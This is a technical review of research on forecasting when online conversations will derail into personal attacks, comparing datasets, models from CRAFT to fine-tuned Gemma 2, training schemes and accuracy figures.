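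Toxicity scores did somewhat better on Twitter. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) examines discussions that followed tweets by news organizations and midterm election candidates. The task was to predict, from the first ten or more replies, whether the rest of a conversation would be more toxic than usual. The researchers compared only conversations that had started with the same number of toxic tweets. Perspective's scores were more accurate than guessing, but information about who had replied to whom and who followed whom was more accurate still. Combining all the information gave an accuracy of 61% to 64%. Removing the toxicity scores made the forecasts significantly worse, so here too they added information that the other data lacked.

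Like Zhang and colleagues' study, this one deliberately removed the most obvious clue, which is how toxic a conversation is at the start. Conversations that began with more toxic tweets generally had more later on. In the news discussions, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to other tweets.

*Nipping in the Bud* (2022) seems to contradict this, reporting no correlation between the hatefulness of the opening tweet and that of the replies in about 1,500 Twitter threads. However, the figures of 30% and 18% exclude direct replies to the opening tweet. A neutral headline about a divisive subject can attract plenty of abuse, so an opening tweet may be a poor predictor of hateful replies even if participants do respond to one another's hostility.

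### Hostility from newcomers on Instagram

*Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram* (Liu, Guberman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a hostility classifier's scores would improve a program's forecasts of whether a hostile comment would follow a series of non-hostile ones. Crowdworkers labeled 30,987 comments on 1,134 Instagram posts, from accounts that seemed to belong mainly to American teenagers.

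The model's AUC was 0.84 when forecasting one hour ahead and 0.82 at ten hours. Both are much higher than the figures for Wikipedia, partly because the task allowed more clues. The researchers had found about half of the posts by searching for words common in hostile comments, and the other half had none of those words. They also didn't pair posts by author or topic. Some people attract hostility repeatedly, and adding the comments on the same author's previous post to the words of the current comments helped most, raising the AUC at three hours from 0.790 to 0.828.

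The researchers trained a separate classifier to detect hostile comments and ran it on every comment the forecaster had seen. They then gave the forecaster the number of comments that scored above 0.3, the biggest jump in score between neighboring comments, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The AUC stayed at 0.790, so the scores added nothing to what the forecaster already had from the comments' words. The scores might still have been useful alone, because the classifier had computed them from much the same information.

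In 494 of the 591 posts that received hostile comments, the first hostile comment came from somebody who had not commented on the post before. In one case, an outsider posted an insult after thirty birthday wishes, and the poster's friends retaliated. Nobody could have predicted the insult from the birthday wishes. Zhang and colleagues avoided such cases by requiring the attacker to be one of the two people who had opened the conversation, so the two studies measure somewhat different things.

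The scores became useful once hostility had appeared. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict which posts would receive at least ten hostile comments and which would receive only one, using everything up to and including the first hostile comment. Adding the classifier's scores raised the AUC from 0.808 to 0.825, and giving extra weight to the first hostile comment raised it to 0.879. Mentioning a user, writing "you" and swearing all made ten or more hostile comments more likely.

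### The same programs on both tasks

If toxicity scores forecast poorly only because the classifier was trained to detect toxicity rather than forecast it, a program trained to forecast should do about as well at forecasting as a detector does at detection. In *Preemptive Toxic Language Detection in Wikipedia Comments Using Thread-Level Context*, Karan and Šnajder (2019) trained the same kinds of program for both tasks. The detectors judged whether an existing comment was toxic, while the forecasters read a comment and predicted whether someone would post a toxic reply to it. The positive examples for forecasting excluded threads that had already turned toxic.

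The programs had an F1 of 0.88 to 0.90 for detection, but only 0.56 to 0.62 for forecasting, where guessing would give 0.50. The forecasting programs were trained on the outcome they had to predict, so training on the wrong target can't explain their low scores.

The labels, however, exaggerate the gap between detection and forecasting. Karan and Šnajder counted a comment as toxic if an existing toxicity classifier had given it a high score and someone other than its author had deleted it. A detector could therefore do well by imitating that classifier, even where it was wrong. When the researchers checked 100 examples by hand, only 51% of those labeled toxic really were. A forecaster can't be expected to find warning signs before a reply that was mislabeled as toxic. Better labels would probably lower the detection scores and raise the forecasting scores, but nobody has rerun the experiment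 with them here, so the size of the true gap is uncertain.

Letting the programs read the whole thread instead of just the latest comment made little consistent difference. Context helped more in preliminary tests that did include threads with earlier toxic comments. Karan and Šnajder explain that one toxic comment is a good indicator that others will follow.

Warning signs may also appear too late to be much use. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury studied 26,964 stretches of video game chat, each ending in a message that a player had reported. Their program predicted whether a moderator would act on the reported message, using only the ten messages before it. It was right 61.7% of the time, and 61.8% when it used only the last three messages. Signs of trouble were concentrated in those three, whereas signs of a healthy conversation were spread evenly.

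The researchers conclude that forecasts can't reach back much further than three messages. That is probably true of game chat, where a message averages four words and a dozen players may be talking at once. The average comment in CGA-Wiki has 58 words, so a single comment gives a program far more text than three game messages do.

### Why ordinary people start trolling

An experiment in *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why earlier hostility is such a good predictor. They define trolling broadly, to include personal attacks, swearing and irrelevant posts. They investigated whether it comes mainly from a few unpleasant people or whether circumstances can push anyone into it.

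The researchers paid 667 Americans to take a short quiz and then join an online discussion. Half got an easy quiz, and the other half got a very hard one and learned that they had done worse than average. A questionnaire confirmed that this put them in a bad mood. Everyone then read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 Democratic primary, and had to post at least one comment. The first three comments below the article were troll posts for some participants and inoffensive for the rest. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the discussion for each combination of quiz and comments, so that one bad-tempered person couldn't skew the results.

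Two raters who didn't know which group a post came from judged 35% of posts to be trolling when the quiz was easy and the earlier comments were inoffensive. The share was 68% when the quiz was hard and the earlier comments were troll posts, and just under half when only one of those conditions applied. A bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and earlier troll posts raised them by 68%.

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups, these differences show cause and effect, which the studies of existing conversations cannot do. The percentages are less informative because participants had to comment whether or not they had anything to say, the article was about a heated election, and an off-topic remark about Ted Cruz counted as trolling.

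Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns in 16.5 million comments on the news site CNN.com, where they counted posts flagged by readers as trolling. About a quarter of the flagged posts came from people with no flagged posts in earlier discussions. When the fifth post in a reply thread came from someone new to the thread, it had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four posts had been flagged, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. Some of that increase must come from subjects that make everyone angry, but the experiment suggests that people also follow one another's example.

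A program that predicted whether someone's next post would be flagged reached an AUC of 0.74 using the preceding posts in the discussion, compared with 0.66 using the person's whole record of flagged posts. With all its inputs, it reached 0.78. Liu and colleagues object that this best version has to know who will post next, which a real forecaster wouldn't. But a forecaster would have the preceding posts, which accounted for most of the program's performance.

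A toxicity detector can be a reasonable forecaster once somebody has been hostile, because hostility provokes more of it. CGA-Wiki tests whether a program can predict the first attack, when there is no earlier hostility to detect. Mood also makes prediction harder. In one experiment, participants who had just failed a quiz were more likely to troll from their first comment, and a program reading the discussion would have had no information about the quiz.

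## Models that forecast as a conversation unfolds

The politeness method in *Conversations Gone Awry* uses only the first two comments of a conversation, but trouble often starts later. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil give the example of two Wikipedia editors discussing the dates of a political crisis in Belgium. One asks what a passage refers to, and the other replies with a blunt "No" and says it refers to the crisis of 2007–2011. Nothing else in these two comments looks wrong. Over the next four comments, the first editor asks twice for sources, and the second answers with sarcasm and then with "You can not sanely claim". The conversation later ends in a personal attack.

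A longer window would include that exchange, but a program that waits for six comments can't warn anyone about an attack in the fifth. Very short windows also leave out a lot of information. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained BART, a small language model, to forecast attacks in CGA-Wiki from different amounts of text. Its accuracy was 55.6% with the first two comments, 64.1% with the first four, and 65.4% with everything except the last comment.

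A forecaster used in live discussions has to update its estimate after every comment. CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil introduced in 2019, was the first derailment forecaster to do this while tracking how comments relate to one another.

### How CRAFT works

CRAFT (Conversational Recurrent Architecture for Forecasting) is based on chatbot design because a forecaster has to keep track of the conversation so far, as a chatbot does to write sensible replies. Chatbots learn this from enormous numbers of conversations, but only a few thousand with derailment labels were available. CRAFT therefore learned in two stages, first to write replies, using unlabeled conversations, and then to forecast attacks, using the labeled ones.

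A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. CRAFT has two of these networks. The first, the comment encoder, reads the words of a comment in order:

aₘ = f(aₘ₋₁, wₘ)

Here wₘ is the m-th word and aₘ is the hidden state after that word. The function f, which CRAFT learns during training, determines how much of the old state to keep and how much to take from the new word. The state after the last word, eₖ, represents the whole comment uₖ.

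The second network, the conversation encoder, does the same with whole comments:

cₖ = g(cₖ₋₁, eₖ)

The state cₖ represents the conversation up to and including uₖ. Because each state depends on the previous one, a blunt comment can affect it differently after a friendly exchange than after a tense one. When a new comment arrives, CRAFT only has to encode that comment and update the state.

In the first stage of training, a third network, the decoder, starts from cₖ and predicts the next comment word by word:

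d₀ = cₖ

dₜ = h(dₜ₋₁, wₜ₋₁)

P(wₜ) = o(dₜ)

The decoder's state is dₜ, and o turns that state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts all these functions to give higher probabilities to the words people wrote next. This training needs no labels, so the researchers could use a million conversations from Wikipedia and more than 600,000 from ChangeMyView.

For the second stage, they replaced the decoder with a small three-layer network, s, which turns the state of the conversation into a forecast:

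pₖ = s(cₖ)

CRAFT read every comment in a conversation except the last. Training pushed its forecast towards 1 if the last comment was an attack and towards 0 if the conversation stayed civil. The loss was the same cross-entropy that Wulczyn and colleagues used for their toxicity classifier. This stage also adjusted the two encoders, which until then had learned only what was useful for writing replies.

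When the researchers skipped the first stage, CRAFT did no better than guessing. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2021) points out that CRAFT also reads only the first 80 tokens (words or parts of words) of each comment. It would miss a sarcastic remark at the end of a long comment.

### CRAFT's accuracy and advance notice

CRAFT's accuracy was 66.5% on CGA-Wiki and 63.4% on CGA-CMV. The table compares CRAFT with four simpler methods, with accuracies rounded to whole percentages. Some of the accuracies are calculated from the published error rates.

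| Method | Comments used | CGA-Wiki accuracy | CGA-Wiki false positive rate | CGA-CMV accuracy | CGA-CMV false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | First two | 57% | 52% | 52% | 57% |
| Politeness and prompt types | First two | 59% | 40% | 54% | 40% |
| Politeness and prompt types | Latest two | 61% | 41% | 57% | 45% |
| Word counts | All so far | 61% | 58% | 60% | 46% |
| CRAFT | All so far | 67% | 44% | 63% | 51% |

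Even the crudest method, counting words, improved by four points on Wikipedia and eight on ChangeMyView when it could use the whole conversation so far instead of only the opening comments. CRAFT improved more, and tests with shuffled comments suggest that it made some use of their order. But it also wrongly flagged half of the civil conversations on ChangeMyView.

The published accuracies are probably a little high. Neural networks start training from random values, so the same design gives somewhat different results each time it is trained. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard trained CRAFT ten times and got average accuracies of 64.4% on CGA-Wiki and 60.5% on CGA-CMV. Only their best run came close to the original figures. On average, CRAFT barely beats word counts on ChangeMyView.

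When CRAFT correctly forecast an attack, its first alert came an average of three comments ahead on Wikipedia and four on ChangeMyView. In over half of these cases, moderators would have had at least three hours' notice on Wikipedia and two on ChangeMyView. On Wikipedia, 39% of the alerts came at least twelve hours ahead.

That would be enough time for a moderator to read the conversation and decide what to do. But a program that triggered on every first comment would give the longest notice possible, so long notice alone isn't evidence of skill. CRAFT's early alerts have some value because it is also more accurate than chance, but a system that triggers as readily will tend to trigger early.

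### Transformers, reply structure and votes

Later researchers replaced CRAFT's recurrent networks with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer relates every word directly to every other word instead of carrying a memory from word to word, so it loses less information over long distances. It is also usually pretrained on far more text than any one forum contains.

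Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard were the first to use BERT to forecast derailment. They joined the comments into one text, with a marker between them. BERT can read only 512 tokens, so they repeatedly trimmed whichever comment was longest until the conversation fit. F1 rose by about two points on CGA-Wiki and one on CGA-CMV. They also tried dynamic training, with mixed results.

*Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Altarawneh, Jenkin and colleagues, 2023) gives accuracies for the same models, and the improvement looks smaller by that measure. Accuracy rose from 64.4% with CRAFT to 64.7% with BERT on CGA-Wiki, and from 60.5% to 62.0% on CGA-CMV. On CGA-Wiki, BERT caught 79% of the attacks, compared with CRAFT's 72%, but its false positive rate works out at about 50%, compared with 43%. Most of BERT's gain in F1 on that dataset came from predicting attacks more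 often.

Trimming also discards text. Yuan and Singh (2023), in *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, found that conversations averaged 633 tokens in CGA-Wiki and 823 in CGA-CMV, both over BERT's limit. Their model has two levels, like CRAFT, but uses transformers at both. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on ten times as much text, encoded each comment separately, and four more transformer layers combined the results.

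This hierarchical transformer was no better than plain BERT until Yuan and Singh gave it a second task, which was to predict how many comments remained before the attack. If the attack was the fourth comment, the right answers after the first three comments were 3, 2 and 1. For civil conversations, the right answer was a large fixed number standing in for "never". Training minimized a weighted sum of the two losses:

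L = 0.3 × L(distance) + 0.7 × L(attack)

The second task gives the model information about timing that a single label for the whole conversation lacks. It raised accuracy on CGA-Wiki from 62.9% to 65.2%, but accuracy on CGA-CMV stayed at about 64%. During this training, the model always read at least the first half of a conversation, because shorter openings contained too few signs of trouble and made the model worse.

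Yuan and Singh also pretrained the model to identify which earlier comment each new one replied to. They concluded that this didn't help, because F1 fell on both datasets. But accuracy stayed the same on CGA-Wiki and rose by two points on CGA-CMV, to 66.2%. The false positive rate fell from 46% to 39% on CGA-Wiki and from 45% to 33% on CGA-CMV. The version with the lower F1 might therefore be better for a moderation team with little time to review false alarms.

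Altarawneh and colleagues put the reply structure into the model itself. Their program represents a conversation as a graph, in which each comment is a point. Lines connect a comment to the one it answers, to its own replies, and to other comments by the same person. Each point starts with a list of numbers, vᵢ, which for the text comes from BERT. The program then updates it using the neighboring points. Leaving out a scaling constant, the update is

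new vᵢ = σ(αᵢᵢW₀vᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼWᵣvⱼ)

The sum covers the neighbors j of comment i. The weight αᵢⱼ is larger for neighbors that resemble comment i, Wᵣ is a table of learned numbers that depends on how comments i and j are related, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Two comments can therefore affect each other even if there are ten others between them on the page.

The graph raised accuracy on CGA-Wiki from BERT's 64.7% to 66.4%, and adding each comment's author raised it to 66.9%. On CGA-CMV, where the program could also use readers' votes on each comment, accuracy rose from BERT's 62.0% to 64.7% with everything included. Votes helped more than authors' identities, but a live system might gain less from votes because recent comments have had little time to collect them.

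Altarawneh and Jenkin (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Conversation Derailment Forecasting Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, later added statements from a database of commonsense knowledge to help the program follow emotional shifts. They report a further improvement on both datasets.

It is hard to tell which of these designs is best. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard's BERT had an accuracy of 62.0% on CGA-CMV, but Yuan and Singh's attempt to reproduce it scored 65.7%. That difference is larger than most of the improvements the papers attribute to their new designs. The test sets are also small. The CGA-Wiki test set has 840 conversations, so the margin of error on any one accuracy is about three percentage points.

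### Thirteen models under the same conditions

Tran and colleagues addressed this problem by training and testing 13 models in the same way. The models were CRAFT, eight transformers similar to BERT, and four larger language models that generate text. They trained each one five times and averaged the results.

The language models needed only a small adaptation. Tran and colleagues gave each one the conversation so far and asked whether it would derail into a personal attack "now or at any point in the future". They then compared the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

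pₖ = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Fine-tuning on labeled conversations adjusted these scores. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models on the three datasets.

| Model | CGA-Wiki | CGA-CMV, original | CGA-CMV, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 64.8% | 61.8% | 62.8% |
| BERT-base | 66.5% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.2% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 67.8% | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
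| Phi-4 14B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.2% | 71.9% | 71.0% |

Six years of new models raised accuracy by about eight points on the large CGA-CMV dataset and by four on CGA-Wiki. Most of the improvement on CGA-CMV came from fewer false alarms. CRAFT wrongly flagged 55.5% of civil conversations and Gemma 2 flagged 34.2%, but Gemma 2 also caught slightly fewer attacks (76%, compared with 81% for CRAFT).

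Only the four large language models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reached 70% on that dataset. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Phi-4, the largest of the four, came third. Among the smaller transformers, the large version of each model beat the base version by at most one point, while replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base added 2.8 points. RoBERTa's extra pretraining seems to have mattered more than additional parameters.

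The large language models also accepted up to 8,192 tokens of input, while BERT and related models accepted 512, which cut off the oldest part of a long conversation. The longer input may explain some of the large language models' lead, but probably not much, since Gemma 2 scored only 2.3 points lower when it was given just the latest comment.

Much of the improvement depended on the threshold. A single forecast above the threshold triggers an alert, so the risk of a false alarm grows with every comment. If each forecast had a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, a civil conversation with five forecasts would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9⁵). A threshold of 0.5 is therefore usually too low. Tran and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of conversations. For the six best models, this threshold averaged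 0.65 and was above 0.5 in 28 of 30 training runs.

Without this tuning, those six models lost between 1.3 and 3.6 points. Gemma 2 lost the most and fell to 67.4%, level with the much smaller DeBERTaV3-large. The four large language models led the two best smaller ones by an average of 1.8 points with tuning, but by less than one point without it. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had tuned CRAFT's threshold, but neither Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard nor Yuan and Singh mention tuning theirs, which may be one reason their results are hard to reconcile.

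### Summaries and generated replies

Tran and colleagues' models go straight from the conversation to a probability. Two other methods use a language model to write something first.

In *How did we get here?*, Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarize how people were treating one another and then forecast derailment from the summary. An ordinary summary of one argument about capitalism lists each speaker's opinions on markets and regulation. A summary of its dynamics, which the researchers had people write as an example, is more useful for forecasting derailment because it describes a sincere answer, a rude dismissal, some sarcasm, an apology and a calmer ending.

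On 100 test conversations, GPT-3.5's forecasts were right 67.3% of the time with summaries of the dynamics, 58.3% with ordinary summaries, and 60.0% with the full text. The lead over the full text is about seven conversations, so its size is very uncertain. CRAFT was right only 56.0% of the time, but the researchers limited it to one forecast, three comments before the end, instead of its usual forecast after each comment. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) adapts the method to GitHub, with instructions based on how conversations derail there.

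Summaries may be more valuable for saving moderators' time. In a small experiment with 20 conversations, students who read GPT-3.5's summaries were right 59% of the time and took 45 seconds per conversation. Those who read the full text were right 60% of the time and took 132 seconds. Unlike a probability alone, a summary can also give a moderator a reason for the alert.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan forecast derailment by having a language model write possible continuations of a conversation. They first trained the model, Mistral 7B, on real conversations, because ordinary chatbots are unlikely to write insults. Mistral then wrote five continuations for each test conversation. A second model classified each continuation, together with the real comments, as derailed or not, and the majority result became the forecast.

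The method turns forecasting into detection, which is much easier. The researchers measured the difference by training BART twice on CGA-Wiki. Its accuracy was 95.5% with the whole conversation, including any attack, and 65.4% without the last comment.

This 30-point gap helps show why forecasting is hard. Like Karan and Šnajder's forecasters, the second version of BART had the right training target, but its labels were much more reliable. It also made its forecasts at the same point in the conversation as in training, so having a label only for the ending was not a problem. The detection score is somewhat inflated because CGA-Wiki contains only blatant attacks. Even so, most of the gap must come from the comments themselves, which contain either too little information about what will follow or information BART couldn't use.

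Generating continuations closed some of the gap, raising accuracy on CGA-Wiki from 65.4% to 69.2% when BART made the predictions and from 64.5% to 71.4% when Mistral did. The best version reached 93.8% on a second dataset, drawn from ChangeMyView. That task was easier because the last comment was either a personal attack or one that had changed the original poster's mind. BART reached 84.2% on it even without continuations.

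### Knowing when a conversation will end

These two methods had information a live system would lack. Hua and colleagues cut every conversation three comments before its end or before the attack, and Zhang, McKeown and Muresan stopped just before the last comment in their main test. Each program therefore made one forecast per conversation, shortly before the outcome. A live system has to make a forecast after every comment and avoid a false alarm each time, and Kim and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a system knows when a conversation is about to end.

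Tran and colleagues report how often each model predicted derailment and then changed its forecast by the end of the conversation. From these figures we can calculate how accurate each model's final forecasts were, and so estimate how much the knowledge helps.

| Model | CGA-Wiki, live | CGA-Wiki, final forecast only | Large CGA-CMV, live | Large CGA-CMV, final forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
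| CRAFT | 64.8% | 65.2% | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Knowing when to forecast raised scores by two to five points on ChangeMyView and by about one point or less on Wikipedia. The true advantage may be larger, because Tran and colleagues chose the thresholds for live forecasting, and a threshold chosen for the final forecast would probably do better.

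The table also makes the case for generated continuations look weaker. Tran and colleagues' Mistral, which wrote no continuations, got 68.9% of its final forecasts right on CGA-Wiki. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's version without continuations scored only 64.5% on essentially the same task, and it predicted derailment too often, which suggests that a better threshold would have helped. Better training or tuning might therefore have produced over half of the seven-point improvement that Zhang and colleagues attribute to continuations.

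Their own tests with less of the conversation support the same conclusion. With only the first four comments as input, continuations raised accuracy by less than one point. With only the first two, continuations raised accuracy by 0.8 points when BART made the judgements and lowered it by 1.5 points when Mistral did.

Kim and colleagues then tried using generated replies in live forecasting on the large CGA-CMV dataset. At each tense moment, the program wrote ten possible next comments and used them to revise Gemma 2's estimate. This did not improve accuracy, which was 70.2% when the program averaged the resulting probabilities and 70.0% when it took a majority vote, compared with 70.9% for Gemma 2 alone. The generated replies were useful, however, for deciding when to delay an alert.

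### Small and old models

The best results all come from models that were small or old when researchers tested them. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues still treated Gemma 2, from 2024, as the best available forecaster. In August 2026, *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* used RoBERTa-large, from 2019, as a state-of-the-art baseline. It notes that researchers have mainly tested large language models on summaries or complete dialogues, rather than comment by comment.

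Apparently no one has published a test of 2026's frontier models on live derailment forecasting. The closest published test is Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's, in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, was 65.1% accurate on CGA-Wiki. They gave it four examples instead of training it, and it predicted derailment for 74% of the conversations, although only half derailed. With so much overprediction, tuning the threshold might improve accuracy considerably, so this result probably understates what GPT-4o could do.

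Gemma 2's 71% accuracy should therefore not count as a limit on what AI can forecast. Newer models understand implied meaning and long texts much better and might notice signs that BART and Gemma 2 missed, though they still couldn't know about an old grudge that nobody mentions.

Testing these models fairly will require new conversations. Wikipedia talk pages and Reddit threads are public, and Hua and colleagues warn that even GPT-3.5 might have been trained on the complete conversations. A newer model could do well on CGA-Wiki or CGA-CMV partly because it has memorized how the conversations ended.

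## What models learn when only the ending is labelled

CGA-Wiki and CGA-CMV have only one label per conversation, so developers must choose which stages of a conversation to train a forecaster on and how to label each stage. The two usual methods are static training and dynamic training.

### Static and dynamic training

Take a conversation of five comments, and let y be 1 if the fifth is a personal attack and 0 if it is civil. The program never reads the fifth comment. Static training uses the conversation once, with the first four comments as input. Dynamic training also uses earlier, shorter versions of the conversation, all with the same label. The last column shows a cautious form of dynamic training that Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard used.

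| Input | Static | Dynamic, all stages | Dynamic, last three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | – | y | – |
| u₁, u₂ | – | y | y, weight 0.5 |
| u₁, u₂, u₃ | – | y | y, weight 0.5 |
| u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ | y | y | y, weight 1.5 |

Under static training, the program in effect learns whether the next comment will be an attack. In use, it has to estimate whether any later comment will be. These probabilities can be far apart. Let hₖ be the probability that comment k + 1 is an attack if there has been none so far. If three more comments are coming, and we ignore how each one changes the risk, the probability of an attack among them is

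pₖ = 1 − (1 − hₖ)(1 − hₖ₊₁)(1 − hₖ₊₂)

With a 20% risk at each comment, this comes to 49%.

Tran and colleagues think static training makes forecasts too high at tense moments, rather than too low as one might expect. They describe a conversation in which people exchange hostile remarks, then make up. Static training uses only the full conversation, including the reconciliation, and never a version that stops right after the hostile remarks. Training examples that end at a hostile moment therefore come mostly from conversations that derailed. When a similar moment occurs halfway through a live discussion, the program is likely to predict derailment, even if the participants are about to calm down. Tran and colleagues suggest that this is why the best thresholds were nearly always above 0.5, although it could also be because false alarms accumulate over repeated forecasts.

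Dynamic training should help, because it includes the version of the conversation that stops after the hostile remarks, labelled civil. With unlimited data, it would be the right method, because training would pull the forecast for conversations that look alike after two comments towards the share of them that eventually derail.

But dynamic training can mislead a program that has only a few thousand conversations to learn from. A conversation that ends in an attack may begin with a friendly question, and training then pushes the forecast for that question towards 1. If the question contains no warning sign, the program can fit the label only by memorizing the conversation or by treating something irrelevant as a sign.

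Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard tried to limit this problem when they trained BERT dynamically. They used at most the last three stages of each conversation, because using five produced many false positives. They also gave the fullest version three times the weight of each earlier one, so it makes up 60% of the total weight in the five-comment example. Tripling the weight worked better than doubling it. They concluded that dynamic training has to be fairly conservative, presumably because many conversations that derail show no early signs.

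On CGA-Wiki, dynamic training lengthened the average horizon from 2.60 comments to 2.85, while F1 fell from 69.3% to 68.8%. The share of alerts that came only at the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, though this comparison used only one of the ten models trained with each method. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard consider the lower F1 acceptable in exchange for earlier warnings, although the gain is also small, at a quarter of a comment on average.

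On CGA-CMV, dynamic training raised the horizon from 3.90 to 4.06 comments but lowered F1 from 68.5% to 61.7% and accuracy from 62.0% to 56.5%. The dynamically trained model caught 73% of the attacks, compared with 83% for the static one, and had a slightly higher false positive rate (about 60%, compared with 59%). It was therefore worse at telling the two kinds of conversation apart, not simply more cautious about predicting an attack.

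### Noise in CGA-CMV

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute the problem to noisy data. They ran Detoxify, the open-source toxicity classifier, on both datasets and found that at least one comment before the last scored above 0.5 in 31.9% of CGA-CMV conversations and 0.1% of CGA-Wiki conversations. They regard this earlier toxicity as noise, and argue that dynamic training multiplies it by turning one noisy conversation into as many as three noisy examples.

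However, dynamic training also turns each clean conversation into several clean examples. If the toxic remark is the fourth of five comments, the single static example contains it, but only one of the three dynamic examples does. The share of examples with earlier toxicity should therefore stay about the same or fall, so the explanation works only if noise does more harm in partial conversations than in full ones. It might, because a partial conversation can end at the toxic remark. If everyone then calmed down, the example is labelled clean despite the most obvious warning sign in its text. But a program also needs such examples to learn that hostility can pass.

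We also can't tell from the 31.9% how many labels are wrong. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard don't say how many of these conversations derailed, and when a conversation does derail, an early insult makes its label easier to predict. Some of the remarks may also have been swearing aimed at nobody. The 0.1% for CGA-Wiki is partly due to the earlier filtering with Perspective, because Detoxify was trained on data released by Perspective's developer.

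The poor result may also be because Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard chose the number of stages and the weights using CGA-Wiki alone. Other settings might have suited ChangeMyView better. The dynamic model's average precision and recall on CGA-CMV would give an F1 of 63.5%, but its average F1 over the ten training runs was 61.7%. A gap of that size suggests that some runs also went much worse than others.

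Later comparisons only partly support the noise explanation. Altarawneh and colleagues trained their graph models with and without dynamic training, which used every stage of each conversation. Altarawneh and Jenkin did the same with two versions of the model that adds commonsense knowledge. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model | CGA-Wiki, static | CGA-Wiki, dynamic | CGA-CMV, static | CGA-CMV, dynamic |
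|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.7% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 56.5% |
| Graph, text only | 66.4% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Graph, all inputs | 66.9% | 65.9% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
| Graph with commonsense, GPT version | 64.8% | 64.1% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Graph with commonsense, BRT version | 67.4% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Static training was better than dynamic training in every case. With dynamic training, the text-only graph model lost just 0.8 points on CGA-CMV, about the same as on CGA-Wiki, even though its data were as noisy as BERT's and it used more of the early stages. The other models lost somewhat more on CGA-CMV than on CGA-Wiki. Noise may make dynamic training riskier, but it can't fully explain BERT's 5.5-point drop.

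Dynamic training again lengthened the horizon only slightly, by 0.23 comments on CGA-Wiki and 0.09 on CGA-CMV for the text-only graph model. It doesn't guarantee earlier alerts, since Yuan and Singh's model, which also trained on partial conversations, had the shortest horizon of any model in Altarawneh and Jenkin's comparison on CGA-CMV (3.78 comments). Yet that model's accuracy on CGA-CMV was 64.2%, two points higher than static BERT's. It had learned to predict how many comments remained before the attack, which may have helped it make better use of the early stages.

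### How much models use the earlier conversation

If a model has learned only to recognize hostile comments, it should do about as well when given one comment at a time as when given the whole conversation. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested this by removing the part of CRAFT that carries information forward from earlier comments. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.9% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 57.7% on ChangeMyView. The Wikipedia difference is about 13 of 840 test conversations and could easily be chance. On ChangeMyView it is about 78 of 1,368, so CRAFT probably used the earlier comments there.

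They then tested whether the order of the comments mattered. They took conversations in which CRAFT first predicted derailment at the third comment or later, shuffled everything before that comment, and ran CRAFT again. It no longer predicted derailment in about a fifth of the Wikipedia conversations and 12% of those from ChangeMyView. A program that ignored order would never have changed its forecast. However, many of CRAFT's estimates were probably only just above the threshold when it first predicted derailment, so a slight change could have reversed the forecast.

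A more demanding test was to shuffle the comments in all the training and test conversations. Accuracy was then 65% on Wikipedia, about the same as without any memory. On ChangeMyView it was 59.5%, so comment order seems to account for 3.9 of the 5.7 points that CRAFT's memory added. These are rough estimates, given how much CRAFT's accuracy varies between training runs.

Tran and colleagues repeated the one-comment test with two newer models on the large CGA-CMV dataset. The table gives accuracy for live forecasting and for the final forecast alone.

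| Model | Input | Live accuracy | Accuracy of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large | Whole conversation so far | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Latest comment only | 67.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Whole conversation so far | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Latest comment only | 68.7% | 64.0% |

Live accuracy fell by only 1.0 and 2.3 points. Given one comment at a time, Gemma 2 kept 89% of its advantage over guessing, which suggests that much of its forecasting is recognizing individual comments that sound hostile or tense. Tran and colleagues ran the test only on ChangeMyView, so part of that success may come from detecting earlier insults. CGA-Wiki would be a better dataset for checking this.

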